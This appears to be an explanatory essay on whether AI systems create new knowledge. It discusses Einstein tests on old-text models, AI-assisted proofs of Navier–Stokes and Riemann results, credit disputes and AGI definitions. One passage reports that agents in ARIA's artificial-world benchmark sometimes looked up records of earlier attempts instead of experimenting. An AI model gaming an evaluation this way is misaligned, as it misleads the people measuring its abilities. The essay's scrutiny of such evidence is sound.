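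They did give their old-text models one test of learning something unknown in 1930. They showed the models a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, talkie correctly wrote the decoding function, which only required changing a plus sign to a minus. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples, although the success rate rose slowly with model size. The result is modest, but it is the kind of evidence required for the Einstein test, because talkie can't have memorised Python.

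### How much old text there is

Modern developers have far more text to train on. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, more than 600 times as many as are in TypewriterLM's corpus. Levine and colleagues think they could expand their own corpus to well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But they can use text from as late as 1930, and a developer who has to stop at 1901 or 1911 will find less.

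The quality is also poor, because software has to recognise the letters on scanned pages. When Levine and colleagues trained models on text from conventional recognition software, they got only 30% of the performance they got from human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

For a test about physics, the choice of texts may matter more than their number. About 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus is books from Harvard's library, while Royal Society papers make up 70 million tokens, or 0.13%. The corpus is in English, and talkie's mostly is, but Einstein, Lorentz and Poincaré published their main papers on relativity in German, French or Dutch journals. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) collected only 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. A serious Einstein test would need physics journals from several countries, carefully transcribed with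 their equations intact.

Supporters of the test can reply that Einstein read far less text than any of these models was trained on. Someone who read eight hours a day at 300 words a minute would need more than 700 years to read TypewriterLM's corpus, and about one year to read the Royal Society papers. So there is more than enough old physics for a learner as efficient as a person. This is a good reply if the aim is to measure how efficiently a system learns, as Chollet and Bennett would want. But an AI could then fail because it needs too many examples to learn to read and reason well, and the test would not have measured its creativity.

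### Hints from the future

Later knowledge gets into models trained on old texts in several ways. Libraries attach modern catalogue notes to scanned books, and new editions of old books have modern introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues found that newer recognition software also tends to insert modern facts while transcribing old pages. They filtered their texts for anachronisms, but talkie still knew some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

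Modern influence can also enter during the second round of training. Levine and colleagues used one modern Claude model to judge talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this influenced talkie's behaviour. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting their model's practice answers to words from a passage written before 1913 and a short list of words like "the" and "this". They still used modern models to help write and select the material.

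To check for leaks, they gave models descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and calculated how surprising each one was:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description})}{\text{length in bytes}}.$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a model assigns to the wording. The old-text models' surprise rose for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's stayed fairly level. This is good evidence that the filtering mostly worked, but it can't rule out a single stray footnote about Einstein, which might be enough to spoil this test. The testers should publish the entire corpus so that physicists can search it.

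It would be much simpler to give a modern model a disguised version of the problem. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrote known scientific discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. But an experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows that disguise doesn't work well for relativity. A model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two theories reinterpreted the facts instead of patching up the old account. It was right 87% of the time when the theories had their usual names, but only 48% of the time when the experimenters renamed everything, which is about the same as guessing.

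Relativity was the exception. The model chose Einstein's theory over Lorentz's every time, even with the names removed, because the expression $1/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$ identifies it. The model was right in only 17 of the 48 renamed trials that didn't involve relativity. These results give some support to Zahavy's doubts, but they come from one fairly small model and only five episodes, two of them invented. For the Einstein test, a modern model's success with relativity is very weak evidence.

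Testers can also give the answer away in the prompt. If they describe the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the supposed medium of light waves, they have picked out a clue that looks important in hindsight. Einstein's 1905 paper begins instead with the odd fact that physicists explained the current in a wire differently depending on whether the wire or a nearby magnet was moving. A fairer prompt would list a hundred problems that physicists of the time were working on, most of which led to nothing interesting, and let the AI choose. This would also make the test a better measure of the taste that Hassabis cares about.

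### What Lorentz and Poincaré already had

In 1901 special relativity was closer than the usual story suggests. To explain why nobody could detect the ether, Hendrik Lorentz had proposed that objects moving through it become shorter, as Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes. Joseph Larmor's book of 1900 contained equations equivalent to the ones that now bear Lorentz's name. Henri Poincaré had questioned what it means for distant events to be simultaneous, and had described how to set clocks by exchanging light signals. With a cutoff at the end of 1904, the texts would also include Lorentz's equations in nearly their final form:

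$$x' = \frac{x - vt}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}, \qquad t' = \frac{t - vx/c^2}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}.$$

The Lorentz transformations convert the place and time of an event for one observer into those for another moving at speed $v$ relative to the first. An AI could therefore print the central equations of special relativity by copying Lorentz. Einstein may have made his step beyond Lorentz look larger than it was. *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902* (2026) notes that his later accounts left out how much Lorentz had contributed to the framework that directly preceded special relativity.

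One reply is that the remaining step was the one that mattered. Lorentz thought of the time $t'$ as a mathematical aid and kept the ether with its one true time. Poincaré had nearly all the pieces but kept the ether too. Einstein treated both observers' times as equally real, which made the ether unnecessary. This reply is strong because two of the best physicists of the age had the same facts and didn't take that step. It also means judges can't mark an answer by its equations, since Lorentz's theory and Einstein's predict the same results for these experiments. They have to decide whether the model has understood what the equations mean, which is much more a matter of opinion.

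Another reply is to choose general relativity, where the step was larger, though Einstein had already done part of the work by 1911. He had published the equivalence principle, which says that nobody inside a small closed room can distinguish gravity from acceleration, and had used it to predict that the Sun would bend starlight, though by only half the correct amount. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into one geometry. An AI given these texts would start where Einstein was in 1911 and would still have to do the work that took him four more years. A 1901 cutoff would test the whole achievement far better, but the test might be impossible to pass.

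### One case or many

Even a perfect pass on relativity would be a single success, from which it is hard to estimate how often an AI can make discoveries. If its true success rate across different discoveries were only 5%, it would still pass a single test one time in twenty. Passing ten tests out of ten would be much better evidence. To have a 5% chance of doing that, an AI needs a success rate $p$ for which

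$$p^{10} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.74.$$

Running the same model on relativity fifty times wouldn't solve this, because it would show only how reliably the model finds relativity. It could make things worse if the testers search thousands of pages of output for the sentence that sounds most like Einstein's theory. As with the AAA-game test, the model should have to choose one answer to submit.

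The obvious remedy is to use other discoveries, such as the targets that Levine and colleagues suggest. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, proposes using a recent discovery that isn't in a model's training data and checking whether the model starts to generate the right questions. This test can use full-sized modern models and avoids the shortage of old text. It only works for a short time, though, because the next model's training data will include the discovery, and preliminary results often circulate before the announcement.

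Testers can also create as many discovery problems as they like by building artificial worlds with hidden laws. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) starts from Hassabis's test, divides a physicist's work into four tasks, and tests each separately in such worlds. The model has to find a regularity, state it so that someone else can use it, make predictions, and review the theory. Testing these tasks separately could show where a model fails, whereas the Einstein test gives only a pass or a fail.

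*Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) describes similar worlds that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built to find out whether AI systems can infer new rules or only derive consequences of what they have seen. In one of its two benchmarks, ARIA runs each system 50 times to see how much the results vary. Old texts aren't a source of leaks in these worlds, but records of previous attempts were. ARIA found that in early runs the agents sometimes looked for these records instead of doing experiments.

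Deutsch would presumably object that whoever builds such a world has already written down its laws, so the AI finds nothing its makers didn't know. That is right if "new" means new to humanity, but the objection has less force if it means new to the system, as it must for the Einstein test too. The more serious limitation is that the designer has guaranteed there is a law simple enough to find in the time allowed, a guarantee Einstein didn't have.

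No one working on quantum gravity today passes Altman's version of the test, because the problem is still unsolved. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* considers an AI that does well in artificial worlds and rediscovers old theories, but makes no comparable advance in the real one. The reason might be that the remaining theories in physics are too complicated or that nobody can test them. Such an AI would have passed the Einstein test, and we would learn nothing more about it from Altman's version while quantum gravity remained unsolved.

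## What AI systems have discovered, and how independently

The models trained on old texts are too weak to make the Einstein test informative, so for now the best evidence about knowledge creation comes from problems that nobody had solved. In 2026 AI systems helped to settle several of the most famous ones in mathematics. How much the systems did on their own varies a great deal, and five questions help to compare the cases:

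1. Who chose the problem?
2. Who found the idea that solved it?
3. Who checked the result?
4. Who wrote it up so that other people could use it?
5. Who saw that it mattered?

Few human scientists could answer "I did" to all five questions. Pierre de Fermat posed the theorem that Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, a referee found a gap in Wiles's first version, and Wiles closed it with help from a former student. Wiles still gets the credit because he found most of the proof. An AI shouldn't need five out of five either. But the first and last questions are about the taste that Hassabis considers hardest for a machine, and an AI that only solves problems people chose for it doesn't resolve his doubt.

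Two older systems from Google DeepMind did only a narrow part of the work. AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins, but biologists had worked on that problem for half a century and collected the data it learned from. In 2023 FunSearch used a language model to write many small programs and kept the ones that scored best on a mathematical puzzle. Some of the programs produced better answers than the best known ones, but people had supplied the puzzle and the scoring method.

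Before asking any of the five questions, we need to check that the problem was still unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). GPT-5 had actually done a useful literature search, finding solutions in published papers that a website of Erdős problems had missed.

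### The Erdős problems

Erdős posed many hundreds of problems before he died in 1996. By late summer 2026, Thomas Bloom had catalogued 1,217 of them on his website, and 652 were still open. Some are central to whole subfields, but others never attracted much attention and turned out to be easy once somebody tried, so an AI solving "an Erdős problem" can mean very little. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore presents a benchmark of 68 open problems that Bloom considered especially interesting and difficult. He chose only problems whose solution, if a person had found it, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

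In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model gets one attempt at each problem, and the attempt ends after $300 of computing or 72 hours of work. The model must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The model can run code and delegate work to other agents. It has no internet access, but it gets an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

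GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Astra found a counterexample to one conjecture in 15 hours, for $218, and proved another in 16 hours, for $247. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varied setups. Over all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, Astra solved five problems at least once.

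Across repeated attempts, Astra solved one problem six times out of six, another four out of four, a third two out of four, and the last two one out of three each. All 172 attempts at other problems failed, so success seems to depend much more on the problem than on luck. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. Including failures, Epoch paid about $44,000 per problem solved, and most of that went on finding out which problems Astra could solve.

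A score of 3% probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because the model has to translate its proof into Lean as well as find it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version, a translation few mathematicians could do for $300, was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the written proof could cite.

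Epoch AI reports that 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, and that many of the new solutions came from a single OpenAI release. In August, Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems of this quality in total.

Epoch's run is the clearest evidence that an AI can find a mathematical idea by itself, because nobody steered the model during an attempt and Epoch published the failures along with the successes. OpenAI had disclosed less in August, when it announced ten results by Astra in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the company didn't disclose how many. Readers can't calculate a success rate without that number.

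The August results also show why it can be hard to establish who found an idea. In its first announcement, OpenAI said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least ten years. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean cannot detect when a correct and new proof takes its best idea from someone else.

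### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For a fluid of density 1 that can't be compressed, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, $p$ is the pressure, $\nu$ is the viscosity (how strongly the fluid resists flowing), and $f$ is any outside force, such as stirring. The first equation is Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could determine whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The alternative is a blowup, in which the speed at some point becomes infinite within a finite time. The official problem has four versions. A and B ask for a proof that smooth flows stay smooth forever, while C and D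 ask for an example of a breakdown and allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how it came about. On 1 September the company's researchers heard a rumour that two of the Clay institute's prize problems had been solved. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, with separate groups of agents for the versions that would need a proof and those that would need a disproof. They also gave the agents some easier problems, including a question about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler question in about 50 hours by finding a blowup.

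The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later they collected the most useful insights from each group and shared them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started, and Astra needed another 17 hours to translate it into Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

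By this account, no person supplied any mathematics during those 88 hours. The staff acted as the head of a research group would. They chose the problems, noticed which one was going well, and told agents working separately what the others had found. Pursuing both possible answers in parallel was a good way to avoid steering the agents. After the Euler result, the staff had reason to suspect a blowup, but that reason came from the agents' own work.

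The approach was older. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years building blowups out of an infinite series of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved flow with a smooth force, and together the layers produce a singularity. But infinitely many smooth forces can add up to one that isn't smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth force. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI's system relied heavily on their work and seems to have succeeded in making the total force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story. That seems fair, although that last step was hard enough that they hadn't managed it themselves.

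The rumour had come from a project by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had been using AI models on closely related problems. They announced their own results 12 hours before OpenAI. They hadn't solved Navier–Stokes, so the rumour was false, but it still determined what thousands of agents worked on. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour is enough to start a huge AI effort on their problem.

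Buckmaster also questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from drafts that he and Alpöge kept in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It at first conceded that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that OpenAI later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. Outsiders can't check this, because only OpenAI has the records. The two sides proved different versions of the Euler result, which makes copying less likely in that case.

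In October Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and two colleagues showed that the proof's Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI accepts that its models may have come up with two separate proofs. The computer has therefore checked a different argument from the one mathematicians spent weeks reading in the paper.

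The Clay institute said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would take its time over a review. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims a blowup with no outside force, which would be a stronger result. Nobody can fully check it yet, because they haven't released the numerical data file that one key step needs.

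### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that they cover hundreds of problems across many fields and include advances related to the Riemann hypothesis and two other prize problems. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the Riemann result would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics.

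The discoveries are harder to count than the manuscripts. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta counted 377 and said most came from a single prompt. If so, people guided the model much less on a typical October result than on Navier–Stokes, where they intervened several times. A person may still have prompted the model on hundreds of other problems without success.

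Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on Lean, wrote on 12 November that nobody had yet run the strictest tests on many of the results. Until someone does, most of the 722 manuscripts are best treated as claims, though probably good ones.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, one of which has since passed an outside check. It concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes the forces between subatomic particles. Another Clay prize problem asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI said its model had proved the first half. A committee of five physicists, convened by the company, compared the Lean statement with the real problem and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. The committee published about a million lines of code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which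 its members "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, sees no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except that it was very complicated. He thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. The mass gap has no such programme, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". This distinction between problems with and without a known approach may be a good guide to what AI can do at the moment. A model that can carry out a known approach over a thousand pages without losing track of the argument will settle many problems that people gave up on because they took too much work. A proof of the mass gap would be good evidence that a model can also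 solve problems without a known approach.

OpenAI's model wrote papers on these results, but mathematicians complain that they are almost impossible to follow. Someone will have to rewrite a large part of this material before others can build on it. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics.

### The Riemann hypothesis

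The most famous of the prize problems concerns a function that Bernhard Riemann studied in 1859:

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

This sum is finite when $s$ is greater than 1, and the function can be extended in a standard way to nearly all other numbers, including complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at $-2, -4, -6$ and so on. Riemann conjectured that the real part of $s$ is one half at every other zero. If he was right, the frequency of prime numbers differs from what is expected as little as possible.

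Anthropic made two attempts at the hypothesis in 2026, with very different amounts of human help. In August Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. Anthropic describes Sumner's part as mostly messages such as "keep going". Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a new lower bound related to it. Since Sumner couldn't have guided the mathematics, the idea behind the bound must have come from Claude or from papers it had learned from.

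On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude for several months. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of mathematical transformations, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). Alpöge said he wasn't an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

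Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no ordinary paper. A day later, the organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. They first confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib already stated it, then ran the proof through several independently written checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. Alpöge also claims a more general version of the hypothesis, which the certificate doesn't cover. In early December the Clay institute still hadn't decided whether to give him the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

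Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, a 940-page draft written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people had reported problems that they found in it using AI models. The reports may be wrong, but they suggest that AI systems are becoming useful as referees even when nobody has translated the argument into Lean.

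Some mathematicians were unhappy with Alpöge. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who had been reading Masullo's draft, called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, borrowing an analogy from a colleague, Daniel Litt, defended Alpöge by comparing him to someone who finds the book containing the proof in a library of every possible book and doesn't claim to have written it.

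The image of a library helps explain authorship but makes the achievement sound too small. Nearly every book in such a library is nonsense, and many of the rest contain proofs with a mistake hundreds of pages in, so the whole difficulty is finding the right book.

It is unclear how original the proof is. Tao said in March that mathematicians valued problems like this one because solving them would probably take a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, the proof's 17 million lines contain such an advance, and part of it may be Claude's. But the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Alpöge expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. It may take years to separate the new ideas from the rest.

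The earlier claim by Deutsch's admirer that language models only remix their training data already looks much weaker. No training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If Claude was only remixing, then remixing can do a large part of the work on the most famous open problem in mathematics, and calling it remixing no longer tells us much about its limits.

### Why mathematics leads

Every step of a Lean proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the whole proof. An AI can therefore make thousands of flawed attempts and discard them without anyone reading them. If only one attempt in a hundred is correct, the kernel will identify it, whereas an AI that makes games may misjudge its own drafts and deliver a bad one. Developers can also train a model by rewarding it for each proof the kernel accepts.

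People still have to check that the computer has verified the right thing. Buzzard gives four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof:

1. Does the formal statement match the problem that mathematicians care about?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Software can do the last three, but the first needs a person who understands the problem, and it is easy to get wrong. In Lean, for example, 3 minus 5 is 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. Someone who overlooks this can turn a hard conjecture into an easy one, and an AI may then give a valid proof of the wrong statement. This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis because people had added its statement to Mathlib before the proof existed.

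Lean does not measure how important a question is. It will accept a proof that 4,817 plus 6 is 4,823 as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Epoch needed a person to pick the important problems from Bloom's list and describes the choice as highly subjective. Bloom said of a similar list that every mathematician would wonder why one problem or another was on it.

This helps to explain why all the famous results of 2026 answer questions people had asked long before. A company that wants to impress the public will choose a problem already known to be important. If its model posed a brilliant new conjecture, mathematicians might need years to recognise it, and the company would have nothing to announce until they did. Hardly anyone has been trying to get AI systems to produce new questions, so the shortage of such questions is weaker evidence of inability than it seems.

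Mathematicians could test an AI's conjectures without much difficulty. They could ask it for fifty in one field, mix them with fifty unpublished ones from human specialists, and see which ones other specialists chose to work on over the next two years. Nobody taking part would need to know which conjectures came from the AI.

### The enzyme dispute

Other sciences have nothing like Lean, and this makes it harder to say who discovered what. On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen gave a different picture. The group said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times (2026) in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

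Both accounts could be true, because "helped" can mean anything from tidying a spreadsheet to having the decisive idea. If the Copenhagen group is right, its members had chosen the problem and recognized its importance long before Claude was involved, and they may also have supplied much of the idea. Comparing the complete conversations with Claude against the group's dated laboratory notes could show which claims Claude made first and which the group did.

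The dispute resembles the one between Buckmaster and OpenAI. Researchers now do much of their thinking in conversation with AI models, so the same conversations contain both their unpublished ideas and the model's contributions. A company that announces a discovery should be expected to publish the record of who contributed what, because that record is better evidence of the model's independence than the result is.

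### Whole research projects

Research that leads to a proof or an enzyme also requires deciding what to measure, designing experiments, noticing when they are going wrong, and judging whether the outcome is worth reporting. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do this work. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training.

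The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way. This contrasts sharply with the mathematics. An agent can test whether its code works or its proof is valid as it goes along, but it has no such test for whether its experiment answers the right question or its finding is interesting.

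Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and stronger models are now available. The authors may also have been strict in judging rival answers to their own questions, so a second panel with no stake in the papers would be useful. As it stands, the study is a reason not to assume that an agent that can do every task in a research project can also do the research.

AI companies describe their own work more optimistically. On 6 September OpenAI said that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company adds that people still set its research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person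 to intervene.

Anthropic said in September that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. An increase this large in six months probably reflects a real change, even if the exact percentage depends on what the company counts as leading. The increase doesn't show that Claude decides which questions Anthropic should research.

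Both companies also have a commercial interest in the answer, and nobody outside them has repeated either measurement. An outside team could take a random sample of the projects that Claude is said to have led, read the full logs, and answer the five questions for each one.

### The cases compared

In nearly every case below, an AI contributed to the idea, and sometimes it contributed the most. The first and last columns list only people.

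| Case | Problem chosen by | Idea found by | Checked by | Written up by | Importance seen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems in Epoch's run | Erdős, then Bloom | Astra | Lean | Astra, as Lean code | Erdős and Bloom |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Clay institute, then OpenAI's staff | OpenAI's agents, building on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Lean; Clay's review continues | OpenAI's system, in a paper that doesn't match the code | Generations of mathematicians |
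| October manuscripts | Mostly earlier mathematicians | OpenAI's model, often from one prompt | Lean for many; strictest tests incomplete | OpenAI's model, in papers that are hard to follow | Mostly earlier mathematicians |
| Yang–Mills, first half | Clay institute | OpenAI's model, building on Balaban | Lean and five physicists | OpenAI's model; written proof unpublished | Mathematicians and physicists |
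| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, then Alpöge | Alpöge (approach) and Claude (key steps) | Lean and Mathlib communities | Nobody yet, apart from the code | Generations of mathematicians |
| Enzyme system | Copenhagen group, by its own account | Disputed | Needs laboratory evidence | Anthropic, in its announcement | Copenhagen group, by its own account |
| Unpublished NeurIPS questions | The papers' authors | Agents, without success | The papers' authors, who rejected both results | No accepted result | The papers' authors |

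## Where the two views part

By late 2026, AI systems had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, but no AI was known to have made a AAA game. Supporters and critics of the game test can accept both facts and still disagree about what counts as general intelligence. They differ on whether a test may require something most people can't do, whether making a game creates any knowledge, and how much one achievement shows about a system's other abilities.

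### Would most people fail?

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, an essay from an online forum, criticizes definitions that require an AGI to do anything any human can do. An AI that met them would have to be as good at physics as Einstein, and as good as the best person at everything else, which is more than the ordinary human ability they seem to require. The essay objects that people call AGI a human-level milestone and then call it distant because no AI reaches a level that almost no human reaches. It would use "strong AGI" for a system that can do whatever an average person can do on a computer, and "superintelligence" for one that equals the best humans.

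The knowledge-creation view may make the same mistake, depending on how important the new knowledge has to be. Nearly anyone can find out something that nobody knew, such as how many snails are in their garden tonight. Even a cheap weather station records something new every minute, so novelty alone would be far too easy a test. But if the knowledge has to matter, most people would fail. Roughly one person in a thousand works as a researcher, and hardly any researcher has produced something comparable to relativity.

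Deutsch can reply that his standard concerns what people could do, and that most people have spent their lives on other things, just as most people who could learn Finnish never do. We believe that strangers could make discoveries because their brains are much like those of people who have. An AI doesn't belong to a species with a record like that, so it has to show its capacity by achieving something. However, copies of a model are far more alike than people are. A thousand copies can try, and if one makes a discovery, the others have the capacity too. So the reply works for AI without lowering the standard, but failure becomes weaker evidence that the system lacks the capacity, because someone can always say that it needed more time or a better problem.

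Another reply is that an AGI should match humanity as a whole. One commenter inverted the essay's title, writing that a definition which *includes* most humans is a bad one, since most humans can't do the interesting things that humanity does. The commenter added that people had for years used "AGI" to mean something powerful enough to be dangerous, which current AI wasn't. The essay's author answered that those warnings were mostly about superintelligence. Whoever is right about the history, the commenter's standard is coherent, but it has to apply to games as well. If an AI has to match humanity, building a AAA game is as fair a requirement as producing a theory of gravity, though a AAA game is too much to ask of an AI that only has to match one adult.

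The last reply is that everyone creates knowledge in childhood. Nobody can explain to a baby that a toy still exists under a blanket, so the baby has to work it out. If that counts, nearly every human passes, which answers the objection. But it also changes the test from one of discovery to one of learning. An AI that works out the hidden rules of an unfamiliar puzzle game has done something similar, and GPT-6 Astra can already do that in fewer moves than most people. This reply therefore weakens the test much more than the other two. Anyone who relies on it has to accept that Astra creates knowledge or explain what the baby does that Astra doesn't.

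Testers could check Deutsch's claim that the capacity is ordinary, though no experiment will settle the part of the dispute that is about the meaning of a word. One comment on the essay suggests requiring an AGI to do every computer task as well as a median human with a month's training. Testers could give several hundred adults a month's training in experimental method, then put them in artificial worlds with hidden laws, like those that ARIA built for AI systems. If most of them found the laws, the standard wouldn't exclude most people, and testers would have a human pass rate to compare with an AI's. If only a few did, supporters of the view would have to acknowledge that they are measuring AI against the most capable people.

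The designers of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small unfamiliar games, did collect numbers like these. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced it, states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. Often six or more did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, under a scoring system that also penalises slow play. So many individuals do badly even on a test designed to be easy for people.

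### Does a new game contain new knowledge?

Studios already know how to make AAA games and release several every year. A critic can therefore argue that an AI that made one would only have automated existing work, even if it was a large amount of work.

That is a fair description of much of the job. *ARC-AGI-3* says current reasoning models can automate a field if they have learned enough about it and if there is an exact way to check whether a result is correct. Much engine programming meets both conditions, because models are trained on a lot of graphics code and a test can measure whether a program runs at 60 frames per second. Asset production meets only the first. Models are trained on many pictures of wooden doors, but no program can verify that a particular door looks right in a particular room.

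Programs can do some of the testing of a game, but some of it requires people. The ARC Prize Foundation checked its own games by having programs take random actions for up to a million steps, looking for crashes and for levels that a player could win by luck. It rejected a level if random play would win more often than once in 10,000 tries. But to find out where a level was confusing, the staff had to watch recordings of people getting stuck.

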